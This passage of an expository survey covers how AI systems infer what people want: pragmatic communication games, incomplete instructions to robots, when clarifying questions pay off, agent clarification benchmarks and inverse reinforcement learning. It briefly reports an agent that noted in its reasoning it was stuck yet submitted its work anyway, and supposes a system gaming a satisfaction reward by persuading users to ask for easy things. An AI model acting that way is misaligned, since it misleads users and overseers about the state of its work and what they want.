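U_present is the expected reward in the first patch, and U_future is the expected reward in a random later one.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). Suppose also that the tourist always picks the mushroom that looks best and breaks ties at random, as Sumers and colleagues' simulated tourists almost always do. The expected rewards are then:

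| Message | First patch | Each later patch | Total for 2 patches | Total for 3 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 2.43 |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.57 |

The instruction is best for a single patch. For two patches, the guide should warn about blue mushrooms, which helps a little now and more later. For three or more, the best message is about green mushrooms, although the first patch contains none. Sumers and colleagues found the same shift when they simulated all 84 possible first patches with horizons from 1 to 10. For a single patch, instructions earned the highest possible average, 1.75. At longer horizons, guides who could use both kinds of message always chose descriptions.

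To test whether people do this, the researchers recruited 119 participants online to play the guide, of whom 99 passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each of the 99 advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. The guides saw the tourist's next patch and knew whether zero, one or three unknown patches would follow. They chose from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and they never learned how the tourists did. Guides preferred instructions when no unknown patches followed and descriptions when some did, and 96 of the 99 used both.

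The researchers then tested how much simulated tourists could learn from these messages. Picking at random earns 0 in an average patch, and perfect picking earns 1.75.

| Tourist | Expected reward in a later patch | Reward lost over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Receives no message | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

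For the last column, the tourists also learned from their own picks. The tourist that infers the horizon uses the form of the message as a clue. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only of the first patch, so this tourist concludes little about other patches, whereas a description suggests that the guide meant something more general. Of two other pragmatic tourists, the one that always assumed a short horizon earned only 0.83, and the one that always assumed a long horizon earned only 0.91. The tourist that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that knew it, probably because the guides didn't follow the theory exactly.

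Most of the gain from pragmatic inference came from instructions, where a literal reading loses the most. A literal tourist who can't find the named mushroom picks at random, which few people would do. This assumption makes instructions look worse over long horizons than they would be with a sensible listener. The descriptions also had the advantage of giving exact values. An everyday description such as "I don't really like the blue ones" would be less useful.

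The guides were also more honest than the model predicted. Saying that spots are worth +2 would get tourists to pick spotted mushrooms more reliably, but the guides regularly gave the true value, +1. This behavior fits a speaker who follows Grice's maxim of Quality better than it fits one who cares only about results.

### What people leave out when they instruct a robot

In the mushroom game, people chose complete messages from a menu, so it can't show what they leave out when they write freely. Xu and Wu (2026) studied this in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* with 50 college students who had no experience of robotics. Each student watched 15 videos of a simulated robot arm doing a task, such as putting a banana in a bowl or clearing up toys. For each video, the students worked out what the robot's user had wanted and wrote how they would ask another person for it, producing 750 instructions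 in total. The researchers had them address a person because people may speak more literally when they think they are talking to a robot.

Xu and Wu divided each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. For each component, they recorded whether the instruction named it directly, referred to it in a way that depends on the scene ("the bin on the left"), or left it out. They also counted how many events the instruction spelled out separately. Two AI models proposed the labels, and two people checked them all.

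| Events in the task | Average words | Components mentioned | Components named directly | Events spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 86% | 58% | 66% |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 74% | 27% | 21% |

For longer tasks, people wrote somewhat longer instructions but relied much more on the listener to fill in what they left out. How they shortened their instructions depended on the task. When no simple rule covered all the events, 63% of instructions listed the events one by one, compared with only 12% when a rule did, as with "put all the black objects in the bin".

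The researchers then tested three models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Two were *vision-language-action models* (the "VLA" of the title), and the third, Cosmos3-Edge, was a *world-action model*, which also predicts how the scene will change as the robot moves. The tests covered 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts for each instruction. Xu and Wu had a language model write new instructions in the styles of the students' sentences, so that they could control what each one left out. Other participants tried to pick the human sentence from a pair and were right 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing.

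The best model was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. The last two rows below cover only tasks with several events, which were harder even with complete instructions.

| What the instruction did | Success with a complete instruction | Success with this one |
|---|---|---|
| Identified things by reference to the scene | 38.0% | 35.2% |
| Stated the result instead of the action | 38.0% | 33.5% |
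| Left out the objects and destinations | 38.0% | 26.9% |
| Stated only a purpose or preference | 38.0% | 22.8% |
| Grouped several events in one clause | 23.5% | 15.9% |
| Described the events as a set | 23.5% | 13.1% |

π0.5 did well when it had to find "the yellow fruit", or infer that a banana that should be in the bowl needs moving there. It did badly with "I want to clear the table", and when it had to split "all the fruit" into separate pieces. It lost 44% of its successes when the instruction described events as a set, compared with 7% when the instruction referred to the scene. The other two models showed the same pattern. This is a problem because people are least likely to list events separately when there are many.

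The robots' priors seem to have supplied some of the missing information. When an instruction stated only a purpose and named no objects or destinations, π0.5 still succeeded in 18.8% of attempts, about half its rate with complete instructions. Presumably there was only one obvious thing to do in many of the scenes.

Complete instructions didn't make the robots reliable either. On tasks with several events, the model π0-FAST succeeded in 8.2% of attempts when it received all the commands at once and in 19.5% when it received them one at a time. Returning the arm to its starting position between commands raised π0.5's success rate by another 11.8 percentage points. Neither change gave the robot more information about the task. The results suggest that a general language model could help by splitting a request into steps before passing it on, although it would still have to recognise what "clear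 the table" includes.

The study can't show how often people leave out conditions like sparing the letter. Its labels cover actions, objects and destinations but not things the robot must avoid. The students were also describing a result they had just watched, so they had no unnoticed preferences of their own to leave out.

### Whether alignment needs language

If sentences leave out so much, it may seem better to rely on some other channel. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, argues that this can't work. Value alignment means getting an AI system's objectives to match those of people, and LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, claims that linguistic communication is necessary for it to be robust. His main argument has three premises:

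1. Value alignment is a type of principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent).
2. Principal-agent problems are fundamentally about transferring information, not about conflicting values.
3. Language is a uniquely robust and flexible way to transfer information, to any degree of specificity.

He adds that more complex gaps in information need richer means of communication, and concludes that complex cases of alignment need language.

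The first premise is plausible for any system that acts on someone's behalf. LaCroix supports the second with a result from economics. If the principal and the agent have the same information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done, even if the agent wants something else. So conflicting values are not enough to cause the problem, and they aren't necessary for it either. Suppose one player picks a number and both win if the other guesses it. They want the same thing but will usually lose unless they can communicate.

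The contract result is weaker support than it looks. It comes from an idealised economic model, as LaCroix acknowledges. A contract also controls an agent only if someone can enforce it and the agent cares about the penalty. If a robot prefers to throw letters away and nobody can stop or penalise it, knowing about that preference doesn't keep the letters safe.

It also matters who has the information. LaCroix lists job applicants who know their own skills better than the employer does, and insured people who take risks that the insurer can't see. The better-informed party in these cases may want to mislead, and being able to talk makes that easier. Economists deal with this through outside checks and contracts that reward honesty. Language directly solves the number game because the player who knows the answer wants to share it and the other wants to use it. The same is true when a person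 instructs a well-meaning machine, but not when the person is trying to find out whether the machine means well, since the machine may then have a reason to mislead.

LaCroix supports the third premise by pointing out that language is compositional, so people can combine words into new phrases whose meaning depends on the parts. But program code and mathematical notation are compositional too. The argument also depends on language being the only channel that could work, not just the best one. LaCroix says his arguments at least make plausible the weaker claim that language is highly valuable for alignment, and they support that claim best.

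His second argument compares objective functions (the scores a system learns to optimise) with the hand-written rules of early AI. Those rules failed because nobody could write one for every situation, and he thinks fixed objectives are brittle in the same way. He considers inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative, in which a machine infers objectives from people's behaviour. Many objectives fit the same behaviour, and he further objects that people don't always act on their values and that asking someone what they want is much faster than watching them. He also says values change over time, so training a system in advance isn't enough. These are good reasons to use language, but they don't rule out a slow learner that combines a strong prior with a lot of observation.

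LaCroix doubts that language models fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid, because he thinks they learn the form of language without its meaning. But he also says that, at least for some forms of misalignment, his argument requires only a functional understanding of language. The question is then how the models behave, and Xu and Wu's results with robots are mixed.

He also suggests that if creating a system with language is as hard as creating human-level AI, then aligning suitably complex systems is impossible. This doesn't follow, because the premise would show only that such alignment has to wait for human-level AI. That is a serious problem if people can no longer control the system by then, but the loss of control is a further assumption.

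The view that language is necessary for alignment is compatible with the view that it is the weak link. LaCroix himself says that language is obviously not sufficient for alignment, and people who can talk to each other still often fail to agree on values. The two views would conflict only if some other channel could replace language completely. That is hard to imagine for a request about something that has never happened before, since there is no behaviour to learn from. But a robot might learn an everyday preference, such as keeping unopened post, without any words.

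LaCroix's emphasis on unequal information also shows a limit of the models above, in which the person speaks once and the machine only listens. When the person has forgotten the letter and so can't include it in the instruction, the robot has the missing information, because it can see the letter. It can mention the letter before it acts.

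## Asking questions to recover what was left out

Each question a robot asks takes some of the person's time, and a robot that asked about every object on a table would save them little work. So a robot needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking when it prevents more expected loss than it causes. Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Acting on the wrong reading causes a loss of 10, and asking causes a loss of 1. A robot that acts on the likelier reading without asking has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it loses only 1, so it should ask. Once it is more than 90% sure of a reading, the expected loss from acting without asking falls below 1, and the question is no longer worth asking.

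This assumes that the answer is reliable. If the person misunderstands the question one time in ten, a robot that follows the answer has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Asking the question adds a further loss of 1, for a total of 2, so asking is no better than guessing.

A safe action may also make the question unnecessary. Suppose the probability that the person wants to throw the letter away is 0.8, and the probability that they want to keep it is 0.2. Throwing away a wanted letter carries a loss of 10, but storing an unwanted one carries a loss of only 0.5. Storing it without asking has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is less than the loss from asking.

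The calculation is reliable only if the robot's probabilities are accurate. If the robot wrongly gives the more likely reading a probability of 0.95, it calculates an expected loss of just 0.5 from acting, so it doesn't ask, although the real expected loss is still 2.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for the value of a question. Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the answer, y is an outcome, and U(y) is how good that outcome is for the user:

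V(a | h) = E_o [ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

The first term is the best result the system can expect after hearing an answer, averaged over the possible answers. The last term is the best result it can expect from what it already knows. In the example with two readings, V is 0 − (−2) = 2. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action, even if the answer reveals a lot about the person.

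The value of a question also depends on how the result will be used. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The system could ask about the food or about the wood of the table, and the question about the wood is probably worth more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

### Objects or rules

After "clear the table", 64 outcomes remain possible for the six objects. The robot can identify the intended one with six questions, by asking whether each object should go in the bin. If all 64 outcomes are equally likely, no other series of yes-or-no questions needs fewer on average.

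But if the person has the paper, used or cup rule in mind, only three outcomes are possible, so the robot needs at most two questions. It can ask "Do you want to throw away the used things?" and, if the answer is no, "The paper things, then?" If the three rules are equally likely, it needs about 1.7 questions on average.

Asking about objects works just as well if the robot picks the right objects. Only the paper rule puts the letter in the bin, and only the cup rule puts the clean china cup there, so asking about those two is enough to identify the rule. Asking about the used paper cup would be useless because all three rules put it in the bin. The robot needs so few questions because its prior eliminates 61 of the 64 outcomes before it asks anything.

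An open question such as "Which things should I throw away?" lets the person state the rule in one answer, even if the robot hadn't considered that rule.

The robot may make a mistake if the person's rule has an exception. For example, the person may say "the used things" but want to keep the used china cup, which only needs washing. Let q be the probability that the stated rule has no exceptions. With the same penalties as before, asking the open question and then acting has an expected penalty of 1 + 10(1 − q), which is lower than the penalty for asking six questions when q is above 0.5. The robot could also read its plan back to the person after the open question and go through the objects one by one only if they disagree. The expected penalty is then 2 + 6(1 − q), the lowest of these methods when q is between 1/3 and 3/4.

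### Early systems that asked

Language models made it practical to ask open-ended questions. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and two colleagues proposed generative active task elicitation, in which a language model asks people questions to find out what they want. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the example of two people who both say they like articles about tennis. One follows the professional circuit and the other wants to improve their own game, so they need different articles.

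In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral-Interact, to ask questions before an agent starts work. One of their vague tasks, "Locate the best yoga class in my city", leaves out the city and what counts as best. To produce training conversations, they had one copy of GPT-4 play the user and another play the assistant, which could see a list of the missing details. Mistral-Interact learned from these conversations to ask one question at a time and suggest possible answers.

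It recovered over 70% of the most important missing details. It also correctly judged whether a task was vague over 85% of the time, but 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so calling every task vague would have scored 88%.

### Training a model to ask better questions

Mistral-Interact learned by imitating conversations. Pranav M R and colleagues instead rewarded a model for what its questions achieved. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, written by people, and used each one as follows:

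1. A language model split the description into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"
2. The researchers' program hid between 1 and 15 of the details, and a language model turned the rest into a natural request.
3. The model in training, Qwen3-8B, read the request and questioned a simulated user. This user had the full description but was told to answer only what the model asked.
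4. Qwen3-8B wrote its own description of the picture, and a judge model checked which hidden details it contained.

The reward was the share of hidden details recovered, so 6 out of 10 earned 0.6. Nobody had to label questions as good or bad. The model had 32 conversations about each request, and the training signal for each conversation was its reward minus the average reward for that request. If the average was 0.4, a conversation that earned 0.6 got a signal of +0.2, which made the model more likely to write similar things. Details that the model could easily guess turned up in most of the 32 conversations, so they raised the average and earned little credit.

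During training, the model could ask one question per hidden detail, though it wasn't told how many details there were. One version trained with patient users, who answered every question, and another with impatient users, who could stop at any point and answered about two thirds of the questions on average.

The researchers then tested both versions and the untrained model on 78 new requests. These are the results with patient users:

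| Share of hidden details recovered | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% |

Training hardly changed how well the model guessed, but it made the model's questions far more useful. Asking questions added 13 percentage points for the untrained model and 65 for the model trained with patient users. Training with impatient users brought no clear benefit. When the simulated users were impatient, the model trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, while the model trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

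The trained models were worse at deciding when to stop asking. When the researchers let them choose, with a limit of two questions per hidden detail, they asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. That isn't surprising, because training had taught them which questions to ask but never made them decide when to stop, and the reward didn't penalize asking.

Pranav M R and colleagues also ran a study with 76 people. Each person saw six photographs and, for each one, wrote a request for an image like it. They then answered up to 15 questions per photograph, stopping whenever they liked. The untrained model asked the questions for three photographs, and the version trained with patient users asked them for the other three.

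| Average for each photograph | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although they read and wrote more. The questions may have been longer because the budget counted questions, not words. The last row shows how much closer the final image was to the photograph than an image made from the person's first request, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gain nearly doubled, but both gains are small. People had already written a median of 74 words, so they had probably left out less than the artificial requests did.

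Pranav M R and colleagues compared their trained small model only with the same model before training, so a larger model with good instructions might do as well or better. They also acknowledge that a higher similarity score may not mean a more satisfied user.

### Coding agents with incomplete requests

A bad guess about a picture usually does little harm, but a coding agent that writes and tests software by itself can build a lot of work on a wrong assumption. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reported that models had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones. When they interacted with the user about an incomplete request, their performance improved by up to 74%.

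In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask questions when asking is optional. They created three to five gaps in the information for each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries in SQL. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied that it was irrelevant.

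In the table, "solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| SQL, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| SQL, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| SQL, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
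| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they are. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and a single unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 0.6 chance of asking about each of four gaps has a 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 chance of asking about all four. The share of gaps they asked about is a fairer measure of the agents, but it never exceeded 37% on the software tasks.

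The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs, and they seldom noticed that anything was missing, like the overconfident robot that gave its interpretation a probability of 0.95. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to alignment, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Training seems able to improve how well models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model got better at asking and solved more tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Models newer than the four in the table may also ask more often.

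An agent can't always ask everything at the start. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the request.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to ask all their questions before writing any code. The 100 tasks came from real software jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent could look through the supplied files and question a simulated client without limit, but then had to build the software without further contact. For two of the models, the researchers also measured success when the agent could ask no questions and when it was given the complete requirements.

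| Tasks that passed every test | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the first and last columns for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, passing 67% of the tasks. Even when the client fully explained the initially missing requirements, agents gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of them, depending on the model.

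These gains are probably larger than agents would achieve in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues told the agents to clarify critical details and had a second model check the client's replies for accuracy and completeness. Trinh and colleagues' results are a better guide to how often agents ask when nobody tells them to.

### Requests with too much detail

People can also specify more than they care about, especially when they write out steps. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to fetch medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and give the medication to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it may still go to the empty room first because that was one of the steps.

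In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) developed a method for finding which steps in a task matter. The person describes the task in words and then builds a list of steps. Software removes any steps that later ones imply, though the person can put them back. For each remaining step, the person says whether the action itself matters or only its result, and then says which steps can happen in any order.

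Li and Porfirio tested this online with 61 people. They told 30 of them that the robot had to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor, and let the other 31 choose their own tasks. The researchers also moved objects around in the simulated hospital to see how well the lists would still work.

| Average number of steps | Original list | After automatic removal | After the person's review | After choosing actions or results |
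|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the list, given task | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 | – |
| Taken by the robot with objects moved, given task | 25.1 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| In the list, own task | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | – |
| Taken by the robot with objects moved, own task | 11.5 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

The rows for the given task cover only the 21 people whose lists achieved both goals. Much of the improvement came from the automatic removal, which doesn't involve asking the person anything.

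But a shorter list isn't necessarily closer to what the person wants. Among people who chose their own task, 40% put back at least one step that the software had removed. Even people given a set task added preferences, and one wanted the patient to get the medication before staff received any files. The software may treat a step such as fetching a mop from the laundry room as redundant, but the person may have included it because they want that particular mop. The software can easily find out by asking whether the step matters.

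### Qualities that people define differently

Sometimes a request leaves out more than a single fact. A teacher who wants a program to find "original" essays might mean essays with new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. Holter and colleagues call such a description *soft* to the extent that it allows several valid interpretations.

A study with 62 people and 50 descriptions of school essays tested this idea. Descriptions that people interpreted in more ways tended to get higher softness ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Participants also rated descriptions as they read scripted conversations in which a speaker clarified them. Softness ratings fell by an average of 1.94 points on a five-point scale when the speaker steadily added detail. They rose by 0.73 when the speaker introduced a new aspect and by 0.52 when the speaker contradicted an earlier statement.

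Holter and colleagues then built a system called AttriFy, which uses an estimate of softness to decide when to ask. A language model writes ten interpretations of the description, and a program scores how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 100. If the score is 65 or above, AttriFy asks for clarification. Otherwise, it proposes code that measures the quality in each essay, and it asks further questions if the score is still above 30. This rule accounts for uncertainty but not for how bad a mistake would be, which also affects the value of a question.

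In a second study, 32 people used both AttriFy and an ordinary chat system that proposed code at every step. The two systems did not differ significantly in how well they helped people express and clarify what they meant. Twelve people preferred AttriFy and 16 preferred the chat system, but most of those with a preference chose whichever they had used second. Participants accepted fewer pieces of code with AttriFy, 7.8 on average compared with 10.2, and fewer of these were near-duplicates.

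Further answers often didn't narrow the description. From one answer to the next, estimated softness rose in 85 of 184 cases and fell in 89. One participant first mentioned strong reasoning, then added empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and the integration of findings, and the softness score rose from 39 to 62. Some of these changes may be estimation errors. But if the system starts with a fixed set of possible intentions, an answer can't increase its uncertainty on average. A persistent rise would suggest that people were adding possibilities outside that set, perhaps including some they hadn't thought of before.

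### When there is no finished intention

The image study avoided this problem because participants could look at the photograph whenever they liked. SWE-Clar also had fixed targets. When a client had changed their requirements during the original job, Li and colleagues used the final version, so the simulated client started with requirements that the real client had worked out only later.

Suppose an engineer builds a wind monitor for paragliders. The first prototypes blow over, so she makes the frame sturdier. Then the mobile network has longer outages than she expected, and she changes the code to wait for them to pass. Paragliders tell her they want to know how much the wind varies as well as its current speed, so she redesigns the display. Finally, she realises she doesn't want to build a company around the monitor. She keeps it as a hobby and stops pitching it to investors.

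She probably hadn't wanted a hobby project with a display of wind variability all along. If a system had asked her at the start what the display should show, she might have sincerely answered "the current wind speed". In the example with two readings, a question stops being worthwhile when one answer in ten is wrong, and people's answers about things they haven't tried could easily be less reliable than that. Showing her a rough version might be better. If doing so adds a loss of 1.5 and leads to a correct answer, the total is still lower than the expected loss of 2 from guessing.

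One response to such cases is that a machine shouldn't try to uncover a fixed intention at all. It should help to bring the person's intentions and its own into line with something "bigger" than either. But a machine can take account of changing intentions without assuming that anything like this exists. If θ_t is what the person wants at time t and e_t is what they experience then, the machine needs a model of

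P(θ_{t+1} | θ_t, e_t)

Such a model might predict, for example, that people who build wind monitors often want to show variability after they talk to paragliders. A defender of the first view could say that "bigger" means whatever causes a person's intentions to change, but then the first view is much the same as this model.

Deciding what to do with the prediction is harder. The model may predict that the engineer will lose interest in a company, but not whether the machine should help her pitch to investors today. It also doesn't distinguish a change of mind after talking to users from one after a misleading sales pitch. Most people would trust the first more than the second, so the machine needs some way to judge which changes to respect. That is probably the best reason for wanting something "bigger", but a person could also make that judgement themselves if the machine told them what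 it predicted.

### Questions that shape the answer

The machine's questions also change what people want, which can be useful. One user of AttriFy said its question made them search for what they valued in a narrative essay. But another found that it "kept pulling me back to facts and structure", although that wasn't how they judged whether a piece was honest.

A system may steer people towards what it can handle. AttriFy had to turn every quality into code, and 63% of the resulting functions relied on fixed lists of words. A teacher who goes along with this may end up defining originality in a way that is easy to compute but isn't what they first had in mind. Suggested answers, such as those Mistral-Interact offers, make questions easier to answer but can draw people towards options they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

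Not asking has an influence too, because the system then has to fill the gaps from its prior. Pranav M R and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI agents that chose products for people. When the products had matching prices and ratings, nudges strongly affected many of the agents' choices, but the effect was much weaker when the agents had an explicit profile of the user.

The choice of reward also matters. In training, Pranav M R and colleagues fixed the hidden details before each conversation, so the model couldn't get a higher reward by changing what the simulated user wanted. With real users, a developer might instead reward a system when people say the result matches their request. The system could then score well by persuading them to ask for something easy.

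One way to detect steering is to give similar groups of people the same task but vary the wording and order of the questions between groups. If the groups end up wanting different things on average, the questions have influenced them. This wouldn't show which group ended up with the better intention, though people could compare both results and say which they prefer.

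## What demonstrations convey, alone and beside language

A person who struggles to answer a robot's questions about a table may still be able to clear it while the robot watches. This *demonstration*, the person's own example of the wanted behaviour, needs no shared vocabulary and covers details that few people would think to mention, such as how to hold a full cup. But the robot sees only what the person did, and it still has to work out why before it can clear a different table.

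### From actions to rewards

To infer a reward function from behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning does, the machine needs an assumption about how people act on what they want. If it assumed that people always choose the best action, one slip of the hand would permanently rule out the correct reward function. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

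P(a | R) = exp(β · R(a)) / Σ exp(β · R(a′))

R(a) is the reward for action a, and the sum covers every action a′ the person could have taken. β measures how reliably they pick good actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. The Rational Speech Acts model uses the same kind of rule for a speaker's choice of words.

Suppose a robot watches someone clear the table from the earlier example. The person follows the paper, used or cup rule, and the robot considers all three equally likely. For each object, the action that the person's rule prescribes has a reward of 1, and the other two actions have a reward of 0. With β = 2, the person takes the right action with probability e² / (e² + 2), or about 0.79, and each wrong action with probability 0.11. Bayes' rule then gives the robot these probabilities:

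| What the robot has seen | Paper rule | Used rule | Cup rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used paper cup thrown away | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Used china cup stored | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Used china cup stored, letter thrown away | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All six objects handled by the paper rule | 0.997 | <0.001 | 0.002 |

The used paper cup gives no evidence about which rule the person is following, because it goes in the bin under all three. When two rules give different results for an object, seeing the person follow one of them multiplies the odds of that rule over the other by e², or about 7.4.

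The robot can also apply what it has learned to new objects. If it has inferred the paper rule, it will throw away a magazine it finds on the table tomorrow. A robot that only memorised where the six objects went would have no basis for deciding what to do with the magazine. But the generalisation comes from the prior, which contained just three rules. If the person is actually following a fourth rule, throwing away whatever they have finished with, the robot may still infer the paper rule and throw away a magazine they haven't read yet.

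The formula also treats mistakes as independent. Suppose someone wants their letters filed but keeps putting it off, so the letters stay on the table. The robot starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the person wanting them left there. Each day the letters stay there multiplies the odds in favour by 7.4, so after five days they are 22 to 1 in favour. But the five lapses had a single cause, so they should have counted for much less. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and repeated mistakes mislead a method that assumes random ones.

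### Why behaviour alone cannot fix a reward function

Some ambiguity about which reward function explains a person's behaviour is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguity goes away with more observation. For example, the used paper cup fits all three rules, but the letter distinguishes between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a harder problem, in which the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and bad habits. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They even assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further watching can't help.

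Even then, at least three absurd explanations fit perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and plans as badly as possible.

Any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine then does on the person's behalf, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour could.

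Preferring simple explanations, the natural reply, does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a few symbols to a program for any explanation that fits gives a program for the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations add only a few symbols to that description, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.

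A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it must separate what the person wants from their biases and record how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a description of a real person would need a great many such details, but they don't prove it.

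Simplicity can't even distinguish a realistic explanation from its exact opposite. In the choice formula, exp(β · R) equals exp((−β) · (−R)), so a fairly rational person with β = 2 who wants to keep the letter behaves exactly like a perverse one with β = −2 who wants to throw it away. The two descriptions are about equally simple because they differ only by a couple of minus signs.

Any designer would rule out the perverse explanation, but doing so requires an assumption that doesn't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about one another's motives, so people must share some of these assumptions. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption, and it excludes the perverse letter-keeper. To interpret the person who puts off filing,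 the robot also needs information about procrastination. Researchers have built methods that infer particular biases along with preferences, but someone has to think of each bias first.

The person could say, "I keep meaning to deal with those letters." The theorem still applies, because speaking is behaviour too, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that sentence. So the robot has to assume that people usually say what they believe, which is Grice's maxim of Quality. That assumption seems much easier to get right than a full model of procrastination. It has limits, though, because people's judgements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

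### Teaching and doing

The robot in the table example learned nothing from the used paper cup. Someone just tidying up might well start with that cup because it is nearest, but someone who wants to teach the robot the paper rule would do better to start with the letter or the used china cup.

Each of the other five objects singles out one rule. The letter and the used china cup single out the paper rule, the clean paper cup and the dirty plate single out the used rule, and the clean china cup singles out the cup rule. If the robot knows that the person is choosing the most informative example, it can infer the rule as soon as they pick up an object, before it sees where the object goes.

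That inference is risky if the person isn't teaching. They may reach for the clean china cup only because it is in the way, and the robot will still infer the cup rule. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* lists some signs that could help a robot tell the difference. People who are deliberately demonstrating make sure the learner is paying attention, intend the learner to see the right actions in the right order, and slow down or exaggerate some movements.

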